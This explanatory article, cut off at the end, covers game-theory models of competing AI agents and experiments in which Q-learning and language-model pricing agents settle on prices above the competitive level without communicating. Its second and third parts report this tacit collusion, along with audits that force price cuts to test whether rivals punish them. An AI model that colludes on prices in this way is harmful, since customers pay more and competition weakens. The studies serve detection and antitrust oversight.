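# How competing AI agents interact: tacit cooperation, division into niches, and arms races

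## What are the three patterns, and when does theory expect each?

An AI agent is an AI system that repeatedly chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a program that resets an online shop's prices every hour and a language model that bids for computing time on behalf of a company. Such agents often need the same customers, data or machines as other agents. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain how they interact. Ecology also helps, since biologists have long studied species that live on the same food.

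Three outcomes recur. In *tacit cooperation*, the agents hold back from hurting each other without making an agreement or exchanging messages. Economists call this *tacit collusion* when the agents are sellers or traders and outsiders, such as customers, bear the cost. In *division into niches*, each agent settles on a part of the market, task or resource that the others mostly leave alone. This division can fail, for example when agents built on the same or similar models (a *monoculture*) crowd onto the same choice. In an *arms race*, each side's investment makes the other invest more, while their relative positions change little.

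Each pattern has a standard model small enough to work by hand.

### Two sellers, one set of customers

Suppose two agents, A and B, set prices for two shops that sell the same product to the same people. In each round an agent either holds its price high or undercuts. Its *payoff* is the profit it makes, which depends on both agents' choices. In each cell below, A's profit comes first.

| | B holds | B undercuts |
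|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A undercuts** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A earns 5 by undercutting and 3 by holding. If B undercuts, A earns 1 by undercutting and 0 by holding. A earns more by undercutting either way, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both undercut and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by holding. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two scientists at the Rand Corporation invented around 1950. The political scientist Axelrod uses these numbers to explain it in *The Evolution of Cooperation*.

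Mutual undercutting is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. John Nash proposed the concept in 1950, generalising an idea that Cournot had put forward in 1838. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the agents in it. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) compares it with the *social optimum*, the set of choices with the highest total payoff for the players. Here, two high prices produce the optimum, a total of 6, while the equilibrium produces a total of 2. Despite its name, the social optimum leaves out the customers who pay those high prices, because the table includes only the players' payoffs.

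### Restraint without an agreement

Shops rarely compete only once. In a *repeated game* the same situation recurs, so a rival can respond in the next round to an agent's choice in this one. How much that matters to the agent depends on δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it puts on the next round relative to this one. δ is lower if the agent discounts later profit or if there is a real chance that the two will not meet again.

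Suppose both agents follow a simple rule: hold the price until someone undercuts, then undercut for ever. An agent that keeps to the restraint earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that breaks it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

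δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the gain from one round of cheating. The denominator is the difference between the payoff from a round of cheating and the payoff from a round of punishment. At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and cheating 14. At δ = 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so the high price collapses.

Retaliation of this kind is the simplest case of *enforcement*, a response by rivals that makes it unprofitable to break the restraint. Enforcement works only if the threat is believable. This threat is believable because once both agents are undercutting, they are back in the one-round equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its behavior on its own. The economist James Friedman proved more generally that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a one-round equilibrium by threatening to return to that equilibrium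 for good.

The *folk theorem* goes further. If players care enough about the future, a repeated game has an equilibrium for every achievable set of average payoffs that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on it. Game theorists knew this informally before anyone published it, hence the name. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a stronger version, in which carrying out each punishment must also be in the punisher's interest. Their proof covers every two-player game, but with three or more players it needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward the punishers.

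This result is weaker than it may sound because it allows so many outcomes. In the pricing game, B can't force A's profit below 1. So for patient agents, steady high prices are an equilibrium, and so are steady undercutting and a lopsided arrangement in which A always holds and B undercuts every other round, which gives A an average of 1.5 and B an average of 4. The theorem identifies what patient rivals could sustain, but not which of these outcomes to expect or whether a program that learns by trial and error would reach any of them.

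The algebra shows that restraint is more fragile when detection is slow or there are many sellers. If an undercut goes unnoticed for two rounds, the cheat collects 5 twice before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, which raises the threshold for δ from 0.5 to about 0.71. Suppose instead that n sellers share the profit equally, an undercutter takes all of it for one round, and retaliation then eliminates everyone's profit. Restraint then requires δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten.

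Cooperation is even harder to sustain when the agents know which round is last. Neither can be punished afterwards for undercutting in that round, so both do. Since both will undercut in the last round whatever happens, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end, undercutting throughout is therefore the only equilibrium. Yet Fudenberg and Maskin concede that anecdotes and experiments both suggest that players cooperate in long games with a known end. One explanation they discuss is that players are unsure about their opponent. If there is even a small chance that the opponent will retaliate regardless of profit, a perfectly rational player has reason to cooperate for most of the game.

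The best-known evidence that restraint can emerge among self-interested strategies is Axelrod's computer tournament. He invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and matched every program against every other. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won again in a second tournament with many more entrants, all of whom knew the results of the first. From the records, Axelrod identified four properties of successful strategies: they never defect first, they retaliate when the other player defects, they forgive afterwards, and they are easy to understand. He had expected slow retaliation to do well, but found that prompt retaliation did better, because a delay lets the other player conclude that defection works.

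A strategy's rank in a tournament depends on which other strategies entered, and Tit for Tat needs some cooperative partners to do well. Among programs that always defect, a lone reciprocator loses a little to each partner and gains nothing. A small cluster of reciprocators can do better. With the payoffs above and δ = 0.9, two reciprocators earn 30 each from their meetings, a reciprocator facing a constant defector earns 9, and two defectors earn 10 each. Reciprocators therefore do better than the defectors around them once about one in twenty of their encounters is with another reciprocator.

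This kind of cooperation doesn't need language, trust or even calculation. Axelrod's real-world example is the western front in the First World War, where soldiers in opposing trenches often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. Both sides could have shelled the roads that carried the enemy's rations, but they mostly didn't. The truces held because the same small units faced each other for long periods, so anyone who broke a truce would face the retaliation themselves.

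### Sharing the ground

Restraint of that kind depends on a threat. Rivals can also live side by side with no threat at all, if they draw on sufficiently different things. The standard model comes from ecology. Let N₁ and N₂ be the sizes of two competing populations or, for two AI agents, the numbers of customers each serves. Then

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ · (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ · (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂).

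The left-hand sides are rates of change. K is capacity, the size a population would reach alone, and r is how fast it grows when it has plenty of room. The two αs matter most here because they measure overlap. α₁₂ is the room that one member of population 2 takes from population 1, compared with the room that one of population 1's own members takes. At 0, population 2 takes no room from population 1. At 1, a member of either population takes the same amount. Above 1, a member of population 2 does more harm to population 1 than one of its own members does, as can happen when two species foul each other's surroundings besides eating the same food.

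Whether both survive depends on whether each can grow from a handful of members while the other is already at full size. That gives two conditions, and coexistence needs both:

α₁₂ < K₁/K₂ and α₂₁ < K₂/K₁.

When capacities are equal, this reduces to an overlap below 1 in both directions. Equivalently, the review *Synthetic Ecosystems* states that two species coexist only if competition within each is stronger than competition between them. Each population then limits its own growth before it can drive the other extinct.

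If two populations each have a capacity of 100 and their overlap is 0.5, an established rival of 100 takes up only 50 of a newcomer's 100 places, so the newcomer grows. Both populations settle where N + 0.5N = 100, at about 67 each. Their total of about 133 is more than either could reach alone, because each uses some resources that the other doesn't.

Now raise the overlap to 1.2. The newcomer finds 120 places taken out of 100, and it shrinks. There is still a balance point, at about 45 each, but it works like a pencil standing on its tip. Start the populations at 50 and 40. The larger has 50 + 48 = 98 places filled and keeps growing. The smaller has 40 + 60 = 100 and stalls, and as the leader expands it begins to decline. With equal growth rates the ratio N₁/N₂ changes at a proportional rate of

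r(α − 1)(N₁ − N₂)/K,

so an overlap below 1 erodes any lead and an overlap above 1 feeds it. The leader ends at 100 and the other at nothing. Neuhauser and Pacala, in *An Explicitly Spatial Version of the Lotka–Volterra Model with Interspecific Competition*, use the term "founder control" for this case, in which the start decides the winner.

When capacities are unequal, the weaker population can die out whatever the starting numbers. If the capacities are 100 and 60 and the overlap is 0.7 in both directions, the stronger population at full capacity takes up the equivalent of 70 places, more than the 60 the weaker one has. Two equally strong populations could coexist at that overlap, but a weaker one has to differ more from its rival to survive.

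Full overlap is the case described by the principle of *competitive exclusion*, which holds that two species using the same resource in the same way cannot stably coexist. With α = 1 and equal capacities, any split that adds up to 100 will persist, but nothing restores it after a disturbance. If one side has a capacity of 101 instead, it eventually takes everything. The principle rests on the Russian biologist Georgy Gause's laboratory work with species competing for the same food. Textbooks usually name the equations after Lotka and Volterra. Ribeiro (2025), in *Modeling Income Distribution with the Gause-Witt Population Ecology System*, prefers to credit Gause and the physicist Alexander Witt, who drew the diagrams that separate the four outcomes. He applies the model to the income shares of rich and poor in Brazil. *Resource competition and technological diversity* applies the same equations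 to technologies that displace one another. These uses don't settle whether the equations suit AI agents, which, unlike species, can decide to move to another market.

A small game shows when competing agents would divide a market between them. Suppose two agents compete in a market with two segments. Each can serve only one segment per round, and if both choose the same one, they split its value equally. If the segments are worth 60 and 40 and each agent serves a different one, the agent in the smaller segment would get only 30 by moving, so it stays. This division is a Nash equilibrium of a single round and needs no enforcement. If the segments are worth 80 and 20, the agent in the smaller segment doubles its payoff by moving, so both agents end up in the larger segment with 40 each and the smaller one goes unserved. The agents spread out only if the smaller segment is worth at least half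 as much as the larger. Crowding can therefore be a sensible response to a lopsided market as well as a sign that agents think alike.

### Spending to stand still

Arms races call for a third model, the *contest*, in which rivals spend on the fight itself and none of them gets the money back. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the usual version, and Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out its properties. There is a prize worth V. Each of n agents picks an amount to spend, and its share of the prize (or its chance of winning all of it) equals its share of the total spending. If agent i spends Gᵢ and everyone together spends G, its payoff is

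V · Gᵢ/G − Gᵢ.

One more unit of spending brings the agent V(G − Gᵢ)/G² in extra prize, so it stops when that falls to 1, the cost of the unit. If all the agents are alike and each spends g, then G = ng and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²g) = 1. Each therefore spends

g = (n − 1)V/n².

For a prize of 100:

| Agents | Spending each | Spending in total | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
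| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two agents together spend half the value of the prize competing for it, and ten spend nine-tenths. In every row, each agent gets the same equal share of the prize it would have had if none of them had spent anything. Corchón notes that banning the contest would make every contestant in such a symmetric field better off.

With two agents, the best response to a rival who spends G is to spend 10√G − G. If A opens with 1, B's best response is 9. A then responds with 21, B with about 24.8, and they eventually settle at 25 each. Above 25, the more a rival spends, the less it pays to spend in response: the best response to 36 is 24, and the best response to 100 is to spend nothing. So the model produces an arms race in the strict sense, where each side's spending pushes up the other's, only as spending rises to the equilibrium.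 Runaway escalation requires something outside the model.

One candidate is the agents' goal. If each agent aims to finish as far ahead of its rival as possible, and profit matters only as part of that margin, the same calculation gives 50 each, and their combined spending equals the entire prize. This may be part of what happens with people. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, report that laboratory subjects in Tullock's contest tend to spend more than the equilibrium amount. The explanations they list include a wish to do better than others, mistakes, and the pleasure of winning. Misjudgement can have a similar effect. In the model of *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), players overestimate what their own effort achieves, and their combined spending can exceed the value of the prize. But when overconfidence is high relative to the number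 of players, more of it lowers spending.

Rivals waste the most when they are evenly matched. Suppose one agent values the prize at 100 and the other at 25. In equilibrium they spend 16 and 4, a total of 20, whereas two agents who both valued it at 100 would spend 50. The stronger agent wins four times in five, and its expected profit is 64, more than the 50 it would get from an even split without a fight. According to Corchón, once an agent's valuation exceeds about 2.4 times its rival's, it is better off with the contest than without it and has no reason to want a truce.

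### Where the patterns run together

The pressures these models describe can act on the same pair of agents at once. For example, a repeated contest is also a repeated dilemma. If two agents both spend almost nothing on a prize of 100, each keeps 50. An agent that breaks the truce takes nearly all 100 for one round, after which each goes back to earning 25 a round. By the formula used for the price war, restraint needs δ ≥ (100 − 50)/(100 − 25), or two-thirds. For n agents the threshold is n/(n + 1), about 0.91 when there are ten. As the number of agents grows, total spending without a truce rises and a truce becomes harder to keep.

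A divided market can reflect niches, restraint, or both. Two agents might each serve one region because each is better at it, in which case self-interest alone keeps them apart. Or each could sell profitably in the other's region but stays out for fear of a reply, which is the prisoner's dilemma with "enter" in place of "undercut". The two cases look the same from outside, but they differ in whether an agent would gain by entering the other's region if its rival did not respond. Some arrangements combine niches and restraint. With the segments worth 80 and 20, the agents could take turns in the large one and average 50 each, compared with 40 each when both serve the large one. The agent in the small segment would gain that round by moving to the large one, so the rotation needs a threat of retaliation and holds only if δ is at least 0.5.

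Whether restraint among rivals is welcome depends on who loses by it. When sellers keep prices high, customers pay more. In the network game that Yao and colleagues study, agents bid for shares of a fixed capacity under the same proportional rule as in the contest, and low bids save the agents money at the expense of whoever collects the bids. When the spending is wasted, as with weapons or lawyers, restraint can benefit outsiders too, and Axelrod thought that the United States and the Soviet Union might reach arms control tacitly in this way. When the contest produces something useful, such as research, restraint hurts everyone who would have used the results, and Corchón points out that a planner might sensibly subsidise such a contest.

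## Do pricing agents stop undercutting each other without being told to?

The folk theorem shows that patient sellers could keep prices high, but not that pricing programs would end up doing so. Economists have tested whether they do by letting programs run competing shops in a simulated market and comparing the resulting prices with those expected under competition and under monopoly.

### The market and the yardstick

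Most of these experiments use the same market, in which each seller offers one product and all sellers name their prices at the same time in every round. Economists call this *Bertrand competition*. The pricing table in the previous section allowed only two moves, holding and undercutting. Here a seller can name any price, and a small cut attracts some of the rival's customers but not all of them, because customers' tastes differ. With two sellers, the share of potential customers who buy from seller 1 is

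e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and 2 is the quality of both products. The 0.25 measures how much tastes differ, and the lower it is, the more customers a price cut attracts. The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs the seller 1 to supply.

If each seller picks its most profitable price given the other's, both charge about 1.47. This *competitive price* is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. A monopolist who owned both shops would charge about 1.92, the *monopoly price* (Garra, 2026, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*). Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price reduces the number of buyers from 94 to 73 out of every 100 potential customers and raises each seller's profit from 22.3 to 33.7.

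Undercutting still raises a seller's profit in the short run. If one seller holds its price at 1.92, the other does best by cutting to about 1.66, which raises its profit from 33.7 to 41.2 and leaves the first seller with 20. By the formula for the price war, permanent retaliation deters that cut if δ is at least (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.4. So even moderately patient sellers can sustain the higher price here.

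To compare results, researchers use an index:

(average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, so a price of 1.70 scores about 0.5. Some studies use profits instead of prices. The two versions usually agree, but they differ above the monopoly price, where customers leave and profits fall. If both sellers charged 3.00, the price index would be 3.4 and the profit index −1.6. A low profit index can therefore mean either fierce competition or prices so high that they hurt sellers as well as customers.

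### Programs that learn from scratch

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs run the shops. Q-learning is a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table that estimates how much each price will earn in each situation, where the situation is what the sellers charged recently. After every round it corrects one entry:

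new estimate = (1 − λ) · old estimate + λ · (profit this round + δ · best estimate for the next situation).

λ sets how fast the program learns, and δ is the weight on the future, 0.95 in this market. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random. Learning this way is slow. A program that chooses among 15 prices and remembers both sellers' last prices has 225 situations and 3,375 entries to fill, and the rival's behavior keeps changing in the meantime.

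The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and nobody had designed them to collude. Their profits ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Schildknecht translated the original code into another programming language and found profits in the same range (*Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, 2026). Prices also stayed high when the sellers differed in cost or demand. After a price cut, the programs went through a temporary price war and gradually returned to the higher price. Researchers dispute whether the threat of a price war keeps prices up.

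### Language models as sellers

A real shop would struggle to use such a program, because training it takes a long time and costs money, and rivals could exploit the trained program. Language models need no special training to start setting prices, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) asked in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (latest version August 2026) whether these models would also keep prices high.

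They first tested five models as monopolists. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, so they had two separate GPT-4 agents run competing shops. In every round, each agent received its unit cost, a price ceiling, its notes from the previous round, and the last 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It then explained its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price. In the prompt, they told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not give it the demand formula, suggest keeping prices high or reveal that its rival was a program. The agents could not exchange messages.

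The researchers compared two versions of this prompt in 21 runs each. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and they measured prices over the last 50. The first version added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Prices settled above the competitive level with both prompts. The second prompt led to an average price of 1.69, almost halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The first led to substantially higher prices, some above the monopoly price, and profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether a lower price would usually sell more, it answered yes in all 20 trials under either prompt, so the reminder about lower prices gave it no new information. The difference in prices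 therefore seems to come from what each prompt emphasised.

A shopkeeper could write the first prompt in good faith. Asking the model whether it would collude would not help much either, since ChatGPT told the researchers in 2024 that it wouldn't help them collude with other sellers.

The result also holds for a newer model. In February 2026 the same researchers gave the first prompt to GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72. The same pattern appeared among buyers in another experiment, in which two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the item's full value. Agents told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments each kept an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more often kept 0.6%.

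How high prices go depends on the model as well as the prompt's wording. Garra reran the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using the same two prompts and the same number of runs. The first prompt again produced higher prices than the second, but the agents no longer tended to price high under both. Only 76% of runs with the first prompt ended above the competitive price. With the second prompt, 29% did, and the average price was below the competitive level.

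Other simulations also give mixed results. Neves and Bussmann (Stanford Computational Antitrust, 2026) report that language-model sellers stabilised prices above competitive levels without being told to. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports prices ranging from near-monopoly to competitive, depending on how the researchers set up the agents.

### What pushes prices up or down

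People wrote the prompts in those experiments, but firms can also let a program write them. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two sellers the same instructions. After each batch of simulated markets, another language model read both sellers' records and rewrote the instructions to raise profits. Tian told this model not to turn the instructions into a channel for secret messages.

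Rewriting the sellers' instructions three times barely changed total profit. But prices became steadier, and each seller's profit moved closer to its monopoly level, a difference that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. The improvement carried over to markets with different demand. Among other things, the new instructions favored keeping a stable discount from the other seller's price and avoiding identical prices. The design makes coordination easier because one adviser sees both sellers' records and writes instructions for both, as if two shops had bought the same pricing service. A firm that tuned only its own prompt might end up with instructions to undercut its rival.

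#### Patience

In theory, restraint needs patience on both sides. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with a small version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 by writing a value of δ into each seller's prompt. They ran each pairing ten times:

| Pairing | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 |
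| Two short-sighted sellers (δ = 0) | 1.47 |

In a typical run of the mixed pairing, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. No threat about the future can deter the short-sighted seller from undercutting, but its most profitable price depends on what its rival charges. When the rival charges 1.65, that price is about 1.55, well above the competitive price of 1.47. A patient seller can therefore pull a short-sighted one's price up somewhat just by charging more. Charging 1.60 earns the short-sighted seller only about 1% less than charging 1.55, so the gap between those two prices could easily be imprecision.

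A vaguer instruction had no such effect on GPT-4. Fish and colleagues told it that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, but the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often than before. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future, even to play it down, made the model take the future into account more.

#### Information

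Retaliation also requires the rival to notice a price cut. Let D be the profit from a round of cheating, C the profit from restraint and N the competitive profit. If the rival detects a cut with probability ρ, Keppo and colleagues show that restraint requires

δ ≥ (D − C) / [D − C + ρ(C − N)].

With the profits given earlier, the threshold rises from about 0.4 when detection is certain to 0.57 when ρ is one-half and 0.87 when ρ is one-tenth. In the matching experiment, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58 when one of two patient sellers could not see its rival's past prices.

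More information doesn't always raise prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, agents could see rivals' prices in the set-ups where prices ended at the competitive level. Those agents also received summaries of past prices, so the excerpted comparison can't separate the effects of the two kinds of information.

#### Number of sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient sellers. They compare all the resulting prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two. But each extra seller lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price, so a fair comparison needs separate benchmarks, which follow from the same demand formula:

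| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Price index | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 0.73 | 195 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 208 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 0.42 | 542 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 0.26 | Not within 1,000 |

Three sellers charged what a monopolist would. With more than three, prices fell and took longer to settle, as theory predicts. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion fails with five sellers, because prices never met their test of stability. But the lowest price in the final round still averaged about 15% above the competitive price for five sellers.

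### Markets that mix different models

In most of these markets, a model competes against copies of itself. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) examines in theory how collusion can become easier when two sellers rely on the same pre-trained model. If sharing a model does make collusion easier, having sellers use different models might restore competition.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this in markets with four sellers, using cheap models from four providers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Lee set each model's reasoning to the minimum and ran 11 combinations 20 times each, for 200 rounds per run. With four sellers the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Eight of the combinations show the main results:

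| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

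The GPT markets show why the profit index can mislead. Their sellers earned less than they would have under competition, even though customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last.

Much of the rest depends on where prices start and when they stop falling. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which these two models rarely changed theirs. Prices tended to settle at a higher level in markets that included Gemini. A market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers scored 0.73, compared with an average of 0.48 for single-model markets.

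Mixing different kinds of sellers did not reliably lower prices. The profit index averaged 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the unmixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the market with one seller of each kind, profits came close to the competitive level. Of the seven mixtures tested, this was the only one whose effect remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and only on one of the two statistical tests Lee used. The ranking of models will probably become outdated soon, as Lee expects, and models given more time to reason may behave differently.

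The seller that keeps its price higher tends to profit less than its rival. When Gemini met DeepSeek, Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek's sellers a profit index of 0.87 and Gemini's 0.59. The difference lasted because Gemini cut its price after only 22% of new undercuts once the market had settled. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave two GPT-4 sellers different prompts. The seller with the first prompt charged more and earned less.

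Keppo and colleagues tested two other kinds of difference between agents. When a larger language model was paired with a smaller one, the larger one set the price and the smaller one followed, and they still reached a price of 1.78. They took more than twice as long to settle as two equal models. A language model facing a Q-learning program never settled. Prices ended at 1.51 when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 when it was still adapting. Whether differences between programs protect customers seems to depend on whether one program can follow the other's prices.

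### Restraint or failure to find the price?

High prices might also mean that the agents failed to find the competitive price. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, after repeating a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with language models in place of people. The experiment used a *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and a trade takes place when two offers meet, as on most large stock exchanges.

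Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each had a private limit on what they could pay or accept. Together, the limits implied a competitive price of 2.00 and six trades per round, but no trader knew that. Smith's human traders got close to that price quickly, and by the fifth round their prices were typically 3.5% away from it. The researchers ran the same market ten times with each of three models. In the fifth round, the gap averaged 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 28.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 agents averaged fewer than four trades in every round because they kept improving their offers by a cent without closing a deal.

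This makes a high price weaker evidence of restraint, but it doesn't account for the high prices in the pricing experiments. In Keppo and colleagues' market, short-sighted sellers reached the competitive price almost exactly, so the patient sellers' prices weren't higher because they couldn't find it. Mistakes should also lead to prices both above and below the competitive price, as they did in the double auction, where fifth-round prices averaged 1.82 with GPT-5.4 and 2.24 with Gemini.

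The objection applies more strongly to some of Lee's results. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at the opening 3.00, and each seller earned less than half its competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but all of them would have earned more at a lower price.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

There is little field evidence on language models because firms have only recently begun to set prices with them. Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted generative AI pricing tools. The closest real-world test is a study of older software at German petrol stations, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). Lee reports that in local markets with two competing firms, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had.

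That difference is evidence against the simplest innocent explanation, that the software only helped a station forecast demand or manage its costs, because a lone adopter should then have gained too. One would expect this pattern if programs on both sides weakened competition.

It doesn't show how they did so. Firms choose whether to adopt software, so places where both did may differ in other ways from places where only one did. We also can't tell from margins whether a program learned not to undercut or followed a rule that someone had written. Speed might matter as well. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that prices can rise for every seller when just one adopts faster pricing technology.

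## Are the high prices held up by the threat of punishment?

Suppose two sellers both charge 1.81 in the market from the previous section, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each may keep its price high because it fears the other would retaliate against a cut, because it follows a fixed habit such as always adding the same markup to its cost, or because it misjudges how many customers a lower price would attract. The prices and the price index would be the same in all three cases.

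Many economists call high prices collusion only if they are *enforced*, meaning that rivals' responses would make a price cut unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues used "collusion" in this sense when they reported their Q-learning experiments. Sales records from a market with steady prices can't show whether the prices are enforced, because neither seller makes a cut that the other could respond to.

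### Forcing one seller to cheat

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, force a price cut in a simulated market. They pause the market and copy it, including each agent's history and notes and the random draws still to come. In the copy, they override one agent's price with a lower one for a single round, then let both versions run. Because that price is the only change, they can trace any later difference between the versions to it.

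Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and the researchers force one of them to cut its price by 10%, to 1.63, in a copy of the market. In the untouched market, the rival charges 1.81 in the next round. The response is 1 if the rival charges 1.63 in that round of the copy, matching the whole cut, and 0 if it still charges 1.81.

Even a short-sighted seller would follow the 18-cent cut by about 8 cents, a response of 0.43, so a response above 0 isn't necessarily punishment. Tran and Yu calculate the short-sighted response for each market's prices and look for a response above it.

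In the same study, a seller that cuts its price loses more than it gains if its rival responds with a cut of its own. With 100 potential customers, each seller earns 32.8 per round when both charge 1.81. A seller that cuts to 1.63 earns 36.7 in that round, about 4 more. If it then returns to 1.81 just as its rival drops to 1.63, it earns only 23.0 in that round, about 10 less than before the cut. If the rival had ignored the cut, the seller would have kept the gain.

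A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, so Tran and Yu used the same random seeds in both versions to limit this variation. When they forced no price cut, the models they ran on their own machines gave identical replies in 94–98% of cases. Models reached through OpenAI's servers did so in only 23–45% of cases, which makes those results noisier but doesn't bias them.

### Checking the test itself

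A test that never finds punishment might be unable to detect it. To check for this, Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to hold the monopoly price and respond to any price cut with one round at the competitive price. The model lowered its price by 1.72 times the forced cut, and the cut lost money.

The audit also covered a trading market. Each agent privately learns what an asset is worth and chooses how much to buy or sell. Large orders move the price against the trader, so two traders earn more in total if both hold back. Random orders from other people partly hide the two traders' orders, and the more random trading there is, the *deeper* the market. Agents told to punish cheating did so when they could see each other's orders. When they could see only the total, they mistook random trades for cheating and showed no clear response to real cheating.

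The researchers also used *placebos*, agents with no reason to collude, such as a lone trader or a seller told that only the current round counts. If a placebo holds back as much as the other agents, the threat of future punishment can't explain their restraint.

Changing the currency units can show whether a seller sets prices by a fixed habit. Multiplying every price and cost by ten leaves incentives unchanged, so sellers that respond to incentives should end up with the same price index. One trained model added 0.50 to its cost, close to the competitive markup of 0.47. When the researchers scaled the currency by ten, the model still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73.

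Market depth works in the same way. If the volume of random trading quadruples, a trader should quadruple its orders, but models that didn't reason before answering barely changed theirs. The same pair of Qwen3-8B traders therefore looked highly competitive in a thin market and more restrained than a cartel in a deep one.

### Who punishes?

In the pricing market, the audit distinguishes between sellers whose prices look alike. The rows for trained models show the first training run of each kind.

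| Sellers | Price index | Response to a forced cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| Small model trained against copies of itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | No |
| Same model trained against a seller that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Same model trained against a cheater | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted only | 1.86 | 0.09 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, prompted only | 1.23 | 1.01 | Unclear |

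#### Q-learners

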